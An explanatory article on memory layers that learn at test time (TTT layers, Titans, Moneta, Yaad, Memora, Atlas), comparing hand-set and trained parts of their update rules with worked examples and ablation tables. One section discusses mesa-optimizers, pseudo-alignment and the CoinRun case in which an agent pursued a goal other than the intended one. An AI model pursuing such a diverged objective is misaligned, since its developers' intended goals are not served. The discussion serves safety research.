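# Hand-specified and meta-learned inner losses in models that memorize at test time

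## Inner losses, outer losses and mesa-objectives

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Developers of language models ordinarily train the whole network once, on a huge body of text, and freeze its weights before release. In recent years researchers have also built models that contain a small memory network whose weights keep changing while the released model reads its input. The memory has its own loss, which a person usually specifies by hand, while ordinary training sets much of what surrounds it.

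Engineers care about this arrangement because it affects how well a model uses long documents. It also relates to a concern in AI safety that training can produce a system whose objective differs from the one its developers trained it on.

### Why a fixed-size memory has to compress

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To predict well, it needs some record of the earlier tokens. The transformer, the standard design, keeps a full record by saving two lists of numbers for every token, and it compares each new token with all of them. The record grows with the text, so the work per token grows too. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) keep a state of fixed size and rewrite it at every token. Their work per token stays constant however long the text is, but over a million tokens the network must merge or drop most of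 what it read to fit the state.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) showed the drawback of this in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. They tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts (lower is better), by position within a text. Later tokens should be easier to predict because the model has more context. A transformer's perplexity kept falling through all 32,000 tokens of the test, but that of Mamba, a modern RNN, stopped falling after about 16,000. This is a problem for RNNs because their speed advantage appears only on long texts.

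Their remedy starts from the observation that training is itself a way of compressing. The weights of a large language model hold, in compressed form, a good deal of what was in its training text. So Sun and colleagues made the state of the RNN a small model in its own right, and made each update a step of training on the token that has just arrived:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

W stands for the weights of the small model, xₜ for the current token and ℓ for the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the step size η sets how far. The larger a token's gradient, the more it changes the memory, so a token that the memory already handles well hardly changes it. Sun and colleagues call the component a test-time training (TTT) layer, where "test time" means the period after ordinary training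 ends. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting to the same step.

The older name for such weights is fast weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), a primer for neuroscientists, describes them as weights that change in response to the input and act as short-term memory. Another network, whose parameters come from ordinary training, controls these changes. The idea dates from the 1980s. *Proteus* (2026), a paper on long-context models, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with formalizing it in the early 1990s as a slow network that generates the weights of a fast one. The usual symbols are W for the fast weights and θ for the slow parameters, which stay frozen while the model reads.

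The fast weights in a TTT layer reset to the same initial values, W₀, at the start of each sequence. Their updates then depend on that sequence's content, and none of these updates carry over to the next sequence.

### Storing and recalling a fact

Suppose a message early in a long thread reads "Marta's train gets in at 6:40", and hundreds of messages later someone asks when to meet Marta. To answer, a memory must have stored the time under some label and must look it up with a similar one. Models do this with three projections, matrices that turn a token's list of numbers x into new lists. The key, k = θ_K x, is the label the memory stores the item under (roughly "Marta's arrival"). The value, v = θ_V x, is the content (6:40). The query, q = θ_Q x, comes from the later question, and recall works when the query is close to the key. In a real model, keys and values are long lists of numbers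 spread over many tokens rather than readable labels, and training determines what they represent.

An associative memory returns a whole stored item when given a cue. The classic example is the network John Hopfield introduced in 1982, which stores patterns of plus and minus ones as low points of an "energy" function. If the network holds fewer patterns than its capacity, a noisy or incomplete copy of a pattern moves downhill to the nearest low point, which is the stored pattern itself (*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, 2026). *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes storing and retrieving information as the fundamental job of such networks. Hopfield's network minimizes its energy during recall, by changing its activity while its weights stay fixed. A TTT layer or a Titans memory instead minimizes a loss during storage,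 by changing its weights, and then recalls with a single pass through its small network, without an update.

What should the memory minimize as it stores? *VisionHOPE* (2026), a paper on networks for vision, puts the general form this way: pick an internal objective that measures how well the memory maps each key to its value, and treat optimizing that objective as the learning. Squared error, ‖M(k) − v‖², where M(k) is whatever the memory returns for the key, is about the plainest choice. It is zero exactly when the memory returns the right value, it grows with the size of the miss, and it needs no human labels, because the token supplies both the key and the target. For the simplest memory, a single matrix W that returns Wk, one step of gradient descent on it is

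W ← W + 2η (v − Wk) kᵀ

The bracketed term is the difference between the target value and the value the memory returns, so each update writes only the correction. This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published long before language models. The main alternative in the fast-weight literature, the Hebbian rule, adds each new value regardless of what is already stored: W ← W + v kᵀ.

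The train example shows how the delta rule and the Hebbian rule differ. Arrival times are in minutes past six, so 6:40 is 40, and the key has length one. The memory starts blank, and the step size is 1/2. The first message leaves a gap of 40, so the memory writes 40 and the key returns 40. A second message then says that the train is delayed until 7:10, which is 70. The delta rule finds a gap of 30 and adds 30, so the key returns 70. Repeating the message changes nothing because the gap is now zero. The Hebbian rule adds 70 to 40, so the key returns 110, or 7:50, which matches neither message. If the delta rule used a step size of 1/4 for the second message, it would close half the gap and the key would return 55.

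Facts can also interfere with each other. Suppose Paul's train arrives at 6:20, and his key overlaps Marta's by half (the product of the two keys is 0.5). Before Paul's time is stored, the memory returns 35 for his key, which is half of Marta's 70. The delta rule corrects this by −15, which makes Paul's time right but moves Marta's from 7:10 to about 7:02. With keys of d numbers each, at most d of them can avoid overlapping altogether. Past that point a matrix memory can still keep its total error low, but only by compromising between facts, which is what compression means in practice. Which facts survive depends on the step size, on any forgetting, and on how the projections place the keys.

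The loss is only one part of the update rule, which is the whole procedure that turns old fast weights and a new token into new fast weights. Sun and colleagues prove that the updates of a matrix memory with a squared-error loss add up to the Hebbian sum if the memory starts at zero, uses a step size of 1/2, and always computes the gradient at the starting weights rather than the current ones. In the example, the same loss can therefore yield 70 or 110, depending on how the memory descends it.

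### Two nested loops

A model that memorizes at test time learns at two levels. In the inner loop, the memory trains its fast weights on one input sequence. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the whole network.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Whenever the model reads a sequence, during development and after release | Before release only |
| What it learns from | The tokens of one sequence | A large collection of sequences |
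| What it reduces | The inner loss, typically squared error between recalled and stored value | Usually the error in predicting the next token |
| What it changes | Fast weights W | Outer-loop parameters θ, including the projections |

The outer loop trains θ by differentiating through the inner loop's updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. During development, the model reads a training text, updates its memory as it reads, and makes predictions. The training procedure then computes how a small change in θ would have altered the fast weights and, through them, the predictions. If the model keeps failing at questions like the one about Marta, the outer loop adjusts θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q until the model can retrieve stored arrival times to answer a later question.

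The inner loss matters to the outer loop only through its effect on prediction. If the outer loop minimized the inner loss directly, setting θ_V to zero would be a trivial solution, because every target would be zero and a blank memory would score perfectly. Such a model would store nothing and predict worse, so ordinary training moves away from it.

Irie and Gershman define meta-learning as using learning experiences to acquire or improve the ability to learn, and the outer loop fits that description. Sun and colleagues point out that in earlier work the inner loop typically learned from an entire dataset at a time, so the outer loop needed a large collection of datasets, which are hard to gather. In their work, each sequence is its own small dataset, and the outer loop is the language model's ordinary training. A part of the update rule is meta-learned if the outer loop sets it to make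 the inner loop more useful, and hand-specified if a designer chose it and the outer loop does not change it. One formula can contain both, as in a TTT layer, where the squared error is hand-specified and the keys and values inside it are meta-learned.

### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The standard vocabulary for the safety worry comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar candidates for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no searching itself; a person searched for a shape that would work. The definition depends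 on the algorithm a system runs, so good results alone don't show that a system is an optimizer.

The process that trains a network is the base optimizer, and the criterion it applies is the base objective, for instance next-token prediction. The trained network might itself run an optimization because doing so helps with the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below" (*meta* being "above"), and the objective it optimizes the mesa-objective. Because training selects networks mostly by their outputs, a mesa-objective only has to yield good scores on the training data, and many different objectives may do that equally well. Objective divergence occurs when the mesa-objective and the base objective differ, typically on inputs unlike the training data. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with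 the base objective on the training data but not reliably beyond it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Its apparent goal was to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

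The CoinRun example has a limit that matters for memory networks. Langosco and colleagues inferred the objective "move right" from the agent's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a behavioral objective, the one a system appears to pursue, as distinct from a mesa-objective, the one its algorithm actually uses. Nobody examined the agent's internals and found a search with "move right" as its target, so the agent may have been following a set of habits instead.

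A TTT layer or a Titans memory seems to leave less to guess about, because it runs an optimization by construction and its loss is written in the code. The term "mesa-objective" fits this loss poorly, since Hubinger and colleagues use it for objectives that programmers do not specify directly, and researchers can dispute whether an inner loss counts as one. Still, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building optimization in by hand might remove some sources of pseudo-alignment, and a memory with a written loss looks like an example.

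Two questions follow. Who or what sets each part of the update rule (the loss, projections, step size, momentum, forgetting and starting weights)? And does fixing the loss by hand limit how far a model's learned objective can diverge from its base objective, or can the two still diverge through the parts that training sets?

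## Which parts of the update rule are fixed and which are learned

Titans and later architectures change parts of the TTT layer's update rule, such as the loss or the optimizer, but the split between what the designer fixes and what the outer loop learns stays much the same.

### The TTT layer step by step

Sun and colleagues reached their loss in stages. They started from reconstruction: remove some information from a token x, pass the rest through the memory f, and measure how far the output is from x. This leaves open what to remove, and whether all of x is worth storing. In earlier work on test-time training, researchers designed the task by hand. Sun and colleagues gave the choice to the outer loop instead. They replaced the damaged token with a trainable projection, θ_K x, and the target with another, θ_V x:

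ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

Sun and colleagues call the projections hyperparameters of the loss, because the inner loop treats them as constants. Each choice of θ_K and θ_V defines a different reconstruction task, so the outer loop in effect selects one task from a large family that all use squared error. They consider the task arguably the most important part of the method, because it determines which features of the text W picks up. They also write that it would be a big coincidence if the first family they tried were the best.

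After the gradient step, the layer produces its output with the third projection:

z = f(θ_Q x; W)

θ_Q does not appear in the loss, so it has no effect on what the memory stores during that step. It determines only what the model looks up. In the version of the layer that gave the best results, Sun and colleagues merged θ_K and θ_Q into one projection to make room for other parameters, so each token there looks up the memory under the same label that it stores under.

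A memory consisting of a single number W, which returns W times the key, shows what the loss and the projections each do. Suppose the token is x = (1, 2). The projection θ_K = (1, 0) picks out the first entry and θ_V = (0, 1) picks out the second, so the key is 1 and the value is 2. The loss is then (W − 2)², with gradient 2(W − 2). If W starts at 0 and the step size is 0.25, the first update adds 0.25 × 4 = 1. Repeating the same token moves W to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and on towards 2.

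If we change θ_V to (1, −1) and keep everything else the same, the value becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the same token moves the memory from 0 to −0.5, then −0.75, and on towards −1. The code for the squared error is identical in both cases, but the memory ends up holding a number of the opposite sign. The designer's choice of squared error makes the memory move towards its target, but training determines what that target is.

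The outer loop also has a say in how far the memory moves. Sun and colleagues make the step size depend on the token:

η(x) = η_base · σ(θ_lr · x)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the outer loop trains the vector θ_lr. The base rate η_base is hand-specified. Sun and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the largest value that did not make training unstable, which was 1 for TTT-Linear (whose memory is a matrix) and 0.1 for TTT-MLP (whose memory is a two-layer network). With a base rate of 1, a token for which θ_lr · x is −5 gets a step size of about 0.007, and the first update in the example writes 0.03 instead of 1. If the gate σ(θ_lr · x) were 0, the memory would stay at 0 however large the loss was. The gate never quite reaches 0, but training can push it as close as needed, so the outer loop can in effect switch off the inner loss for particular tokens.

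Training also sets the starting weights W₀. If W₀ were 2 in the example, the first token would leave no gap, so the memory would not be updated. A trained W₀ therefore lets a memory return useful values before it has processed any tokens. W₀ adds very few parameters compared with the projections.

The designer still sets several parts by hand. One is the form of f, which always includes a normalization step and a residual connection (a path that adds the input to the output), because these keep the inner loop stable. Sun and colleagues also tried placing a second network after the memory to produce the reconstruction. This improved results slightly but made training less stable and required much more computation, so they dropped it.

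The number of tokens that share one gradient calculation is also set by hand. If every gradient depends on the weights left by the previous token, the hardware has to process tokens one at a time, and graphics processors are fast only when they work in parallel. Sun and colleagues divide the text into chunks of 16 tokens and compute all 16 gradients using the memory's weights from the end of the previous chunk. W still changes after every token, because the layer adds the gradients one by one, but each gradient is computed from weights that are up to 15 tokens out of date.

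Updating in chunks changes what the memory stores. Suppose four copies of the example token fall within one chunk. The layer measures all four errors at W = 0, so each copy adds 1 and the memory ends at 4, twice its target. Updating after each token would have brought it to 1.875. Inside a chunk, the update therefore behaves like the Hebbian rule. Real keys vary, and the normalization inside f limits the overshoot, but Sun and colleagues still got better predictions with smaller chunks. They chose chunks of 16 tokens as a compromise between quality and speed.

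### How the outer loop trains through an update

The outer loop can train the projections because the updated memory is itself a formula that contains them. For the one-number memory starting at 0, one update gives

W₁ = 2η v k, where k = θ_K · x and v = θ_V · x

For a later token with query q, the layer returns z = W₁q = 2ηvkq, which the rest of the network uses to predict the next token. The prediction error therefore depends on θ_V, θ_K, θ_Q and η, and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to each.

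Suppose q = 1 and the prediction would be best at z = 3, so the outer loss is (z − 3)². With the original projections, one update leaves z at 1. The slope of the outer loss with respect to z is 2(1 − 3) = −4, and the slope of z with respect to θ_V is 2ηkq·x = 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). Their product, (−2, −4), is the slope of the outer loss with respect to θ_V. An outer step of size 0.1 against this slope moves θ_V from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1.4), and the value of the token becomes 0.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 3. One step of ordinary training has moved the memory's target from 2 to 3 without changing the squared-error form of the inner loss. One update now leaves z at 1.5.

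If the outer loop kept changing only θ_V, it would stop when z reached 3. One update closes only half the gap, so the target would have to be 6. The outer loss would then be 0, but the inner loss just after the update would be (3 − 6)² = 9. The outer loop could instead raise the step size to 0.5 and leave the target at 3, which would make both losses 0. The outer loss is the same in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the solution with the smaller inner loss.

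The general case takes more work, but standard software can compute the gradients of gradients because ∇ℓ consists of ordinary differentiable operations. The effect of an early token has to pass through every later update. In the example, the slope of W₁ with respect to W₀ is 1 − 2ηk² = 0.5, so each repeat of the token halves the influence of the starting weights.

Working backwards through a sequence requires the memory's intermediate states, and saving a full set of weights for every token would take too much storage. Sun and colleagues reduced the storage needed by applying gradient checkpointing along the sequence, which saves only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. They also rewrote the calculation to avoid building the separate gradient matrices, which made training more than five times faster.

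The outer loop adjusts only the parameters the designer made trainable. The exponent 2 in the loss and the chunk size of 16 are constants in the code. The chunk size is also an integer, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. A designer could make the exponent trainable, but none of the architectures in the table below does this.

### Momentum and forgetting in Titans

In *Titans*, Behrouz and colleagues use the same squared error between the memory's output for a key and the value, with trained projections for both. They change what happens to the gradient. In the notation used here, the update has two lines:

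Sₜ = μₜ Sₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Wₜ = (1 − αₜ) Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is a running total of recent corrections. The momentum gate μ sets how much of that total carries over to the next token, the step size η sets how much of the new gradient enters it, and the forgetting gate α sets the share of the old memory that the update erases. Each gate is a function of the current token, trained in the outer loop. When μ and α are both 0, the rule reduces to the gradient step in a TTT layer.

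Behrouz and colleagues motivate momentum with an analogy to human memory, in which a surprising event holds a person's attention for a while. They treat the gradient as a measure of surprise and worry that it can become very small after a few surprising tokens, so that what comes next is not stored in the memory. A gate near 1 carries the earlier surprise forward, and a gate near 0 drops it, for instance when the subject changes.

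The one-number memory shows what momentum, the carried-over term, contributes. After the first token (1, 2), W is 1 and S is 1. Suppose the next tokens have a key of 0, as (0, 3) does, so their gradients are 0. With μ at 0.5, the memory moves to 1.5, then 1.75, and on towards 2, although the first token never appears again. With μ at 0.9, it would go on towards 10. At least for a memory this simple, momentum repeats the earlier token's correction and gives no extra weight to the tokens that follow. This fits poorly with the description in *Titans*, where tokens close to a surprising one become more memorable.

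The memory forgets by multiplying each old entry by (1 − α) at every new token. With α fixed at 0.01, an entry keeps about 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 0.01% after 1,000. A fact lasts across a very long text only if α stays extremely close to 0 almost all the time. A constant α that small could not clear the memory when the subject changes, so Behrouz and colleagues let α vary with the token.

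Forgetting also changes the value at which the memory settles. With α at 0.1 and no momentum, repeated copies of the token (1, 2) bring the example memory to about 1.67, where each update erases as much as it adds. The order of operations matters as well. If W is 1.5 when the token arrives and α is 1, the layer computes a correction of 0.25 against the old memory and then erases that memory, so W ends at 0.25. If the layer erased first, W would end at 1. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out this difference between Titans and Mamba2, a recurrent model whose gate clears the whole memory so that the next token is processed as if it were the first.

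Titans also applies a fixed nonlinear function when computing keys, values and queries, and rescales the keys and queries to length one. A small trained convolution after each projection mixes in information from neighboring tokens. In one of the three ways Titans combines the memory with attention (the transformer's method of looking up earlier tokens), the memory receives the output of the attention step instead of the tokens themselves. What the memory stores then also depends on the attention parameters, which the outer loop trains.

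### Seven architectures side by side

*It's All Connected* presents MIRAS, a framework that reduces the design of such a memory to four choices, all made by the designer: the memory's structure, its inner loss, the term that keeps it small or close to its old state, and the algorithm that minimizes the loss. The paper uses the framework to build three new models, Moneta, Yaad and Memora. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a memory that fits a window of recent tokens at each update, while the others fit only the newest token. Its optimizer is Muon, which approximates information about the curvature of the loss.

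In the table, "fixed" means hand-specified and "learned" means meta-learned. "Open" means that the update rule works with any starting weights, so the model's builder chooses them.

| Architecture | Inner loss | Optimizer | Memory shape | Projections | Gates | Starting weights | Chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: gradient descent | Fixed: matrix | Learned | η learned, base rate fixed at 1 | Learned | Fixed: 16 |
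| TTT-MLP | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: gradient descent | Fixed: two-layer network | Learned | η learned, base rate fixed at 0.1 | Learned | Fixed: 16 |
| Titans | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: gradient descent with momentum | Fixed: network with one or more layers | Learned | η, μ and α learned | Open | Fixed: any size |
| Moneta | Fixed: cubed error | Fixed: gradient descent | Fixed: two-layer network | Learned | η and α learned | Fixed: zero in the derivation | Fixed: usually 16 or 64 |
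| Yaad | Fixed: Huber loss, with a learned threshold | Fixed: gradient descent | Fixed: two-layer network | Learned | η and α learned | Open | Fixed: usually 16 or 64 |
| Memora | Fixed: squared error | Fixed: gradient descent | Fixed: two-layer network | Learned | η and α learned | Open, but positive | Fixed: usually 16 or 64 |
| Atlas | Fixed: weighted squared error over a window | Fixed: Muon | Fixed: network with one or more layers | Learned | η, μ and α learned | Learned in pre-training | Fixed: sliding window |

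In every row, the outer loop trains the projections but does not determine the optimizer or the shape of the memory. The gates in the MIRAS models give it more freedom than the step size in a TTT layer, because they produce a separate value for each channel (each position in the token's list of numbers) instead of one number per token.

Yaad is the only architecture in which training changes the formula of the loss itself. It uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and a trained gate sets the boundary between the two for each token. The gate therefore determines which loss from a hand-specified family applies at each step.

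### What the ablations measure

Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one component at a time to find out what each contributes. It starts from linear attention, a simplified form of attention that sums the products of all values and keys, and ends at TTT-Linear. Each model has 125 million parameters and keeps the changes made in the models before it.

| Step | Perplexity | Change | Who sets the new part |
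|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 15.91 | | |
| Linear attention without two of its original components | 15.23 | −0.68 | Designer |
| Equivalent TTT layer | 15.23 | 0 | Designer |
| Trainable starting weights | 15.27 | +0.04 | Outer loop |
| Normalization and residual connection in the memory | 14.05 | −1.22 | Designer |
| Chunks of 16 tokens instead of all 2,048 | 12.35 | −1.70 | Designer |
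| Trainable, token-dependent step size | 11.99 | −0.36 | Outer loop |
| Surrounding network taken from Mamba | 11.09 | −0.90 | Designer |

Perplexity improves by 4.82 points in total. The designer's steps account for 4.50 points, and the two steps that let the outer loop learn something account for 0.32. The largest single gain comes from using smaller chunks, so that the memory's errors are computed with more recently updated weights. The loss formula and the list of trainable parameters stay the same.

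This split understates what training contributes. The models in the later rows could not train stably without the trainable starting weights, even though adding them slightly worsened Sun and colleagues' result. The Mamba step also brings in trained convolutions, so the outer loop accounts for part of its 0.90. A different order of steps might also change the size of each step's effect. Only the step-size row compares a fixed gate with a trained one, and it makes the gate trainable and token-dependent at once, so its 0.36 combines the effects of both changes.

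For Titans, Behrouz and colleagues started from the complete memory and changed one component at a time.

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Long-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 27.01 | 47.83 | 92.68 |
| Without forgetting | 29.04 | 45.11 | 85.60 |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 45.49 | 87.12 |
| Without convolution | 28.73 | 45.82 | 90.28 |
| Matrix memory instead of a deep one | 28.49 | 46.97 | 85.34 |
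| Without persistent memory | 27.63 | 46.35 | 92.49 |

Persistent memory is a set of trained vectors that the model places, unchanged, in front of every input. Behrouz and colleagues rank forgetting as the largest contributor and momentum as the second. But perplexity without forgetting and perplexity without momentum differ by only 0.06, and the table doesn't include variation between training runs, so their order is uncertain. Removing either one has a clearer effect. It raises perplexity by about 2 points and lowers long-context accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Replacing the deep memory with a matrix raises perplexity less than removing either one, but lowers long-context accuracy slightly more.

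These rows show how much the momentum and forgetting terms help, but not how much training the gates helps, because Behrouz and colleagues removed each term instead of replacing its gate with a well-chosen constant. A version with α fixed at some small value would separate the two effects.

Titans and TTT layers minimize the same loss, but their recall can differ widely. Behrouz and colleagues tested both on finding a piece of information hidden in long distracting text. On one version of the test, the TTT layer found it 60.2% of the time in texts of 2,000 tokens and 4.4% of the time in texts of 16,000. The Titans memory, without attention, scored 100% and 80.2%. On another version, the scores at 16,000 tokens were much closer, at 88.4% for TTT and 96.2% for Titans. Behrouz and colleagues attribute the Titans memory's advantage to momentum and forgetting. The two layers also differ in other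 respects, including the form of the memory, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those two terms, but it does show that the inner loss alone is a poor guide to how much a model will remember.

Neither ablation measures how much learning the target helps. The outer loop trains the key and value projections in every row of both tables, including the first row of the TTT table, since linear attention also has trained projections. Measuring the effect would require a row that keeps θ_V fixed while the outer loop trains everything else. Sun and colleagues describe such a layer in their derivation, where the memory reconstructs the token itself, but don't include it in their ablation.

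Even that row would give only a partial answer, because the x that enters a memory layer is usually the output of lower layers, which the outer loop also trains. With θ_V frozen, training could still change the target by changing x. In the example, a lower layer that turned the token (1, 2) into (1, 3) would raise the target from 2 to 3, as the outer step did through θ_V. Freezing the projection would therefore measure how much the model gains from having a separate trained target, and the total value of learning what to store could be larger.

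## The case for a designer choosing the inner loss

The ablations above reveal little about the choice of loss, because TTT layers and Titans use the same one. In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz and colleagues argue that this choice deserves more attention. They say that almost all sequence models use one of two inner losses, and that a designer can derive better ones from optimization theory. The outer loop would still train the projections and gates, but the designer would decide how much large errors count relative to small ones.

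### Two losses behind most sequence models

Behrouz and colleagues call the inner loss the attentional bias, after the psychologists' term for people's tendency to notice some stimuli more than others. They classify sixteen earlier designs by their inner loss. Nine, including TTT layers and Titans, minimize squared error, and one minimizes absolute error. The other six, including linear attention and Mamba, minimize −2 v·(Wk), which is lowest when the memory's output points the same way as the value and is as large as possible.

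The gradient of the dot-product loss is −2vkᵀ. It doesn't contain W, so the update is the same whether or not the memory already holds the fact. This is the Hebbian rule, which turned Marta's two arrival times into 7:50. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two losses in the same way and note that the dot-product loss is the energy function of a continuous Hopfield network.

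Behrouz and colleagues count the transformer among the nine squared-error designs. For each query, attention gives every stored key a similarity score sᵢ and returns the average of the values vᵢ weighted by those scores. That average is the y that minimizes Σ sᵢ‖vᵢ − y‖², so attention solves a squared-error problem.

### Fitting the new token while staying near the old memory

Besides the loss, one of the four design choices in MIRAS is the retention term, a penalty on changing or enlarging the memory that each update minimizes together with the loss. It is less of an addition than it looks, because ordinary gradient descent already contains one. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the old weights. The step Wₜ₋₁ − ηg is the W that minimizes

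g·(W − Wₜ₋₁) + (1/2η) ‖W − Wₜ₋₁‖²

The term with g is a straight-line approximation of the inner loss. Minimizing it alone would push W towards infinity, so the squared term penalizes distance from the old memory. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives g + (W − Wₜ₋₁)/η = 0, which rearranges to the gradient step. In the one-number example, W starts at 0, g is −4 and η is 0.25, so the sum is −4W + 2W². This is lowest at W = 1, the value the memory reached after the first update.

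A designer can now replace either part. Keeping the exact squared error instead of the straight line gives (W − 2)² + 2W², which is lowest at 2/3, so the memory takes a more cautious step. An earlier model called Longhorn uses this version. Adding a penalty on the memory's size, (1/2β)‖W‖², produces forgetting:

Wₜ = (1 − α)(Wₜ₋₁ − ηg), where α = η/(η + β)

If β is 2.25, then α is 0.1 and the example memory ends at 0.9 instead of 1. The forgetting gate in Titans comes from the same kind of penalty, with the step size scaled separately.

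In the formula, α depends on η, but Behrouz and colleagues train a separate gate for each. This is consistent with the derivation, because any α between 0 and 1 and any positive step size correspond to some pair of penalty strengths. So the designer chooses the form of the penalties, and the outer loop sets how strongly each one applies to each token.

### What each loss stores

The main complaint about squared error comes from statistics, where a few extreme values can dominate the fit. Behrouz and colleagues consider two replacements, the Huber loss and the ℓp loss, which raises the absolute error to a power p (squared error is p = 2).

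Suppose a memory is a single number, the key is 1, and the memory's output is off by 0.5 for one token and by 4 for another. With the loss |error|ᵖ, the size of the gradient is p|error|ᵖ⁻¹, which sets how much each token changes the memory. The last column of the table shows what a memory would return if it minimized the total loss over three messages that gave Marta's arrival as 6:40, 6:40 and 7:40.

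| Inner loss | Gradient, error 0.5 | Gradient, error 4 | Arrival time stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | 6:40 |
| Huber, threshold 1 (Yaad) | 1 | 1 | 6:40, to within a minute |
| Squared error (p = 2) | 1 | 8 | 7:00 |
| Cubed error (p = 3, Moneta) | 0.75 | 48 | 7:05 |
| Fourth power (p = 4) | 0.5 | 256 | 7:07 |

The memory stores the median of the three times if the inner loss is absolute error, and the mean if it is squared error. Higher powers move the stored value towards the midpoint between the smallest and largest times.

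Behrouz and colleagues call the p = 1 memory "value-less" because each write depends only on the sign of the error. The term describes a single write better than the memory's contents, since eight writes with a step size of 0.25 still bring the example memory from 0 to its target of 2. The sign function also gives the outer loop no gradient for training θ_V, because a small change in the target doesn't change the sign. Behrouz and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation.

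Moneta uses p = 3, which makes it more sensitive to outliers than squared error would. In the table, an error eight times larger produces a write 64 times larger. Behrouz and colleagues attribute Moneta's high scores at finding information hidden in synthetic noise to the ℓp loss and the retention term, which they say are more robust to noise. The sensitivity to outliers seems at odds with that explanation and with the motivation for leaving squared error. Squared-error models also did almost as well on that test. At 8,000 tokens, Moneta scored 98.8%, DeltaNet (a matrix memory that uses the delta rule) scored 98.6%, and the TTT layer scored 98.0%.

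The Huber loss reduces the influence of outliers because its gradient stops growing at the threshold δ, where the loss changes from quadratic to linear. The version in Yaad uses the squared-error gradient up to the threshold and δ times the absolute-error gradient beyond it, which gives 1 and 1 in the table. The standard Huber loss multiplies the quadratic part by 1/2 so that the two parts join smoothly, which gives 0.5 and 1. Without that factor, an error just under the threshold causes a write twice as large as an error just over it.

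A trained gate computes Yaad's threshold δ for each token, and its output can greatly change how the memory updates. Yaad minimizes plain squared error when δ is very high, but when δ is close to 0, almost every token falls on the linear part of the loss and the memory hardly changes.

Behrouz and colleagues compare this to a coping mechanism, in which human memory protects itself from extreme events. Titans used the opposite analogy, in which surprising events are the memorable ones. Both are reasonable descriptions of people, so a designer can't use the analogies to choose a loss.

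The arithmetic can't determine the right loss either, because that depends on what an outlier means. If the 7:40 in the third message is a typing error, a robust loss keeps the correct time. If it reports a delay, the robust loss keeps an arrival time that is an hour out of date. The error is 60 minutes in both cases, so no function of the error alone can distinguish them. The gates and projections can, because they depend on the token itself. A model might therefore learn to take larger steps after a word like "delayed".

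A third proposal guards against small mistakes in the value. The loss assumes that an adversary can move the target by up to Δ in the worst direction, which turns an error e into |e| + Δ. If the base loss is half the squared error and Δ = 1, errors of 0.5 and 4 give gradients of 1.5 and 5. The memory therefore still gets a substantial update when a value is nearly right. None of the three MIRAS models uses this loss.

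### Changing the retention term

Memora keeps squared error as its inner loss and changes the retention term. All its weights must be positive and add up to a constant, and the cost of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimizing the sum gives

Wₜ = Softmax((1 − α) log Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ)

Softmax raises e to the power of each entry and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Each update multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. Suppose a memory has two weights of 0.5, with α at 0 and η at 0.25, and the gradient is −4 for the first weight and 0 for the second. A TTT layer would raise the first weight to 1.5 and leave the second at 0.5. Memora multiplies the first by e and rescales both, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Because the total is fixed, strengthening one weight reduces all the others.

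Forgetting also works differently. In Titans, an α of 1 removes the old contents, while in Memora a higher α pulls the weights closer to equal. For example, when α is 0.5, Memora changes weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and when α is 1, both become 0.5.

Behrouz and colleagues derive other retention terms that they don't use in the three models. One combines a squared penalty with an absolute one. It shrinks every weight and sets those below a cutoff to zero, so weak memories disappear. Another keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

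Moneta's retention term is harder to interpret. The memory keeps a running total A of its corrections, with forgetting, and computes its weights from the total as

W = A / ‖A‖_qᵠ⁻²

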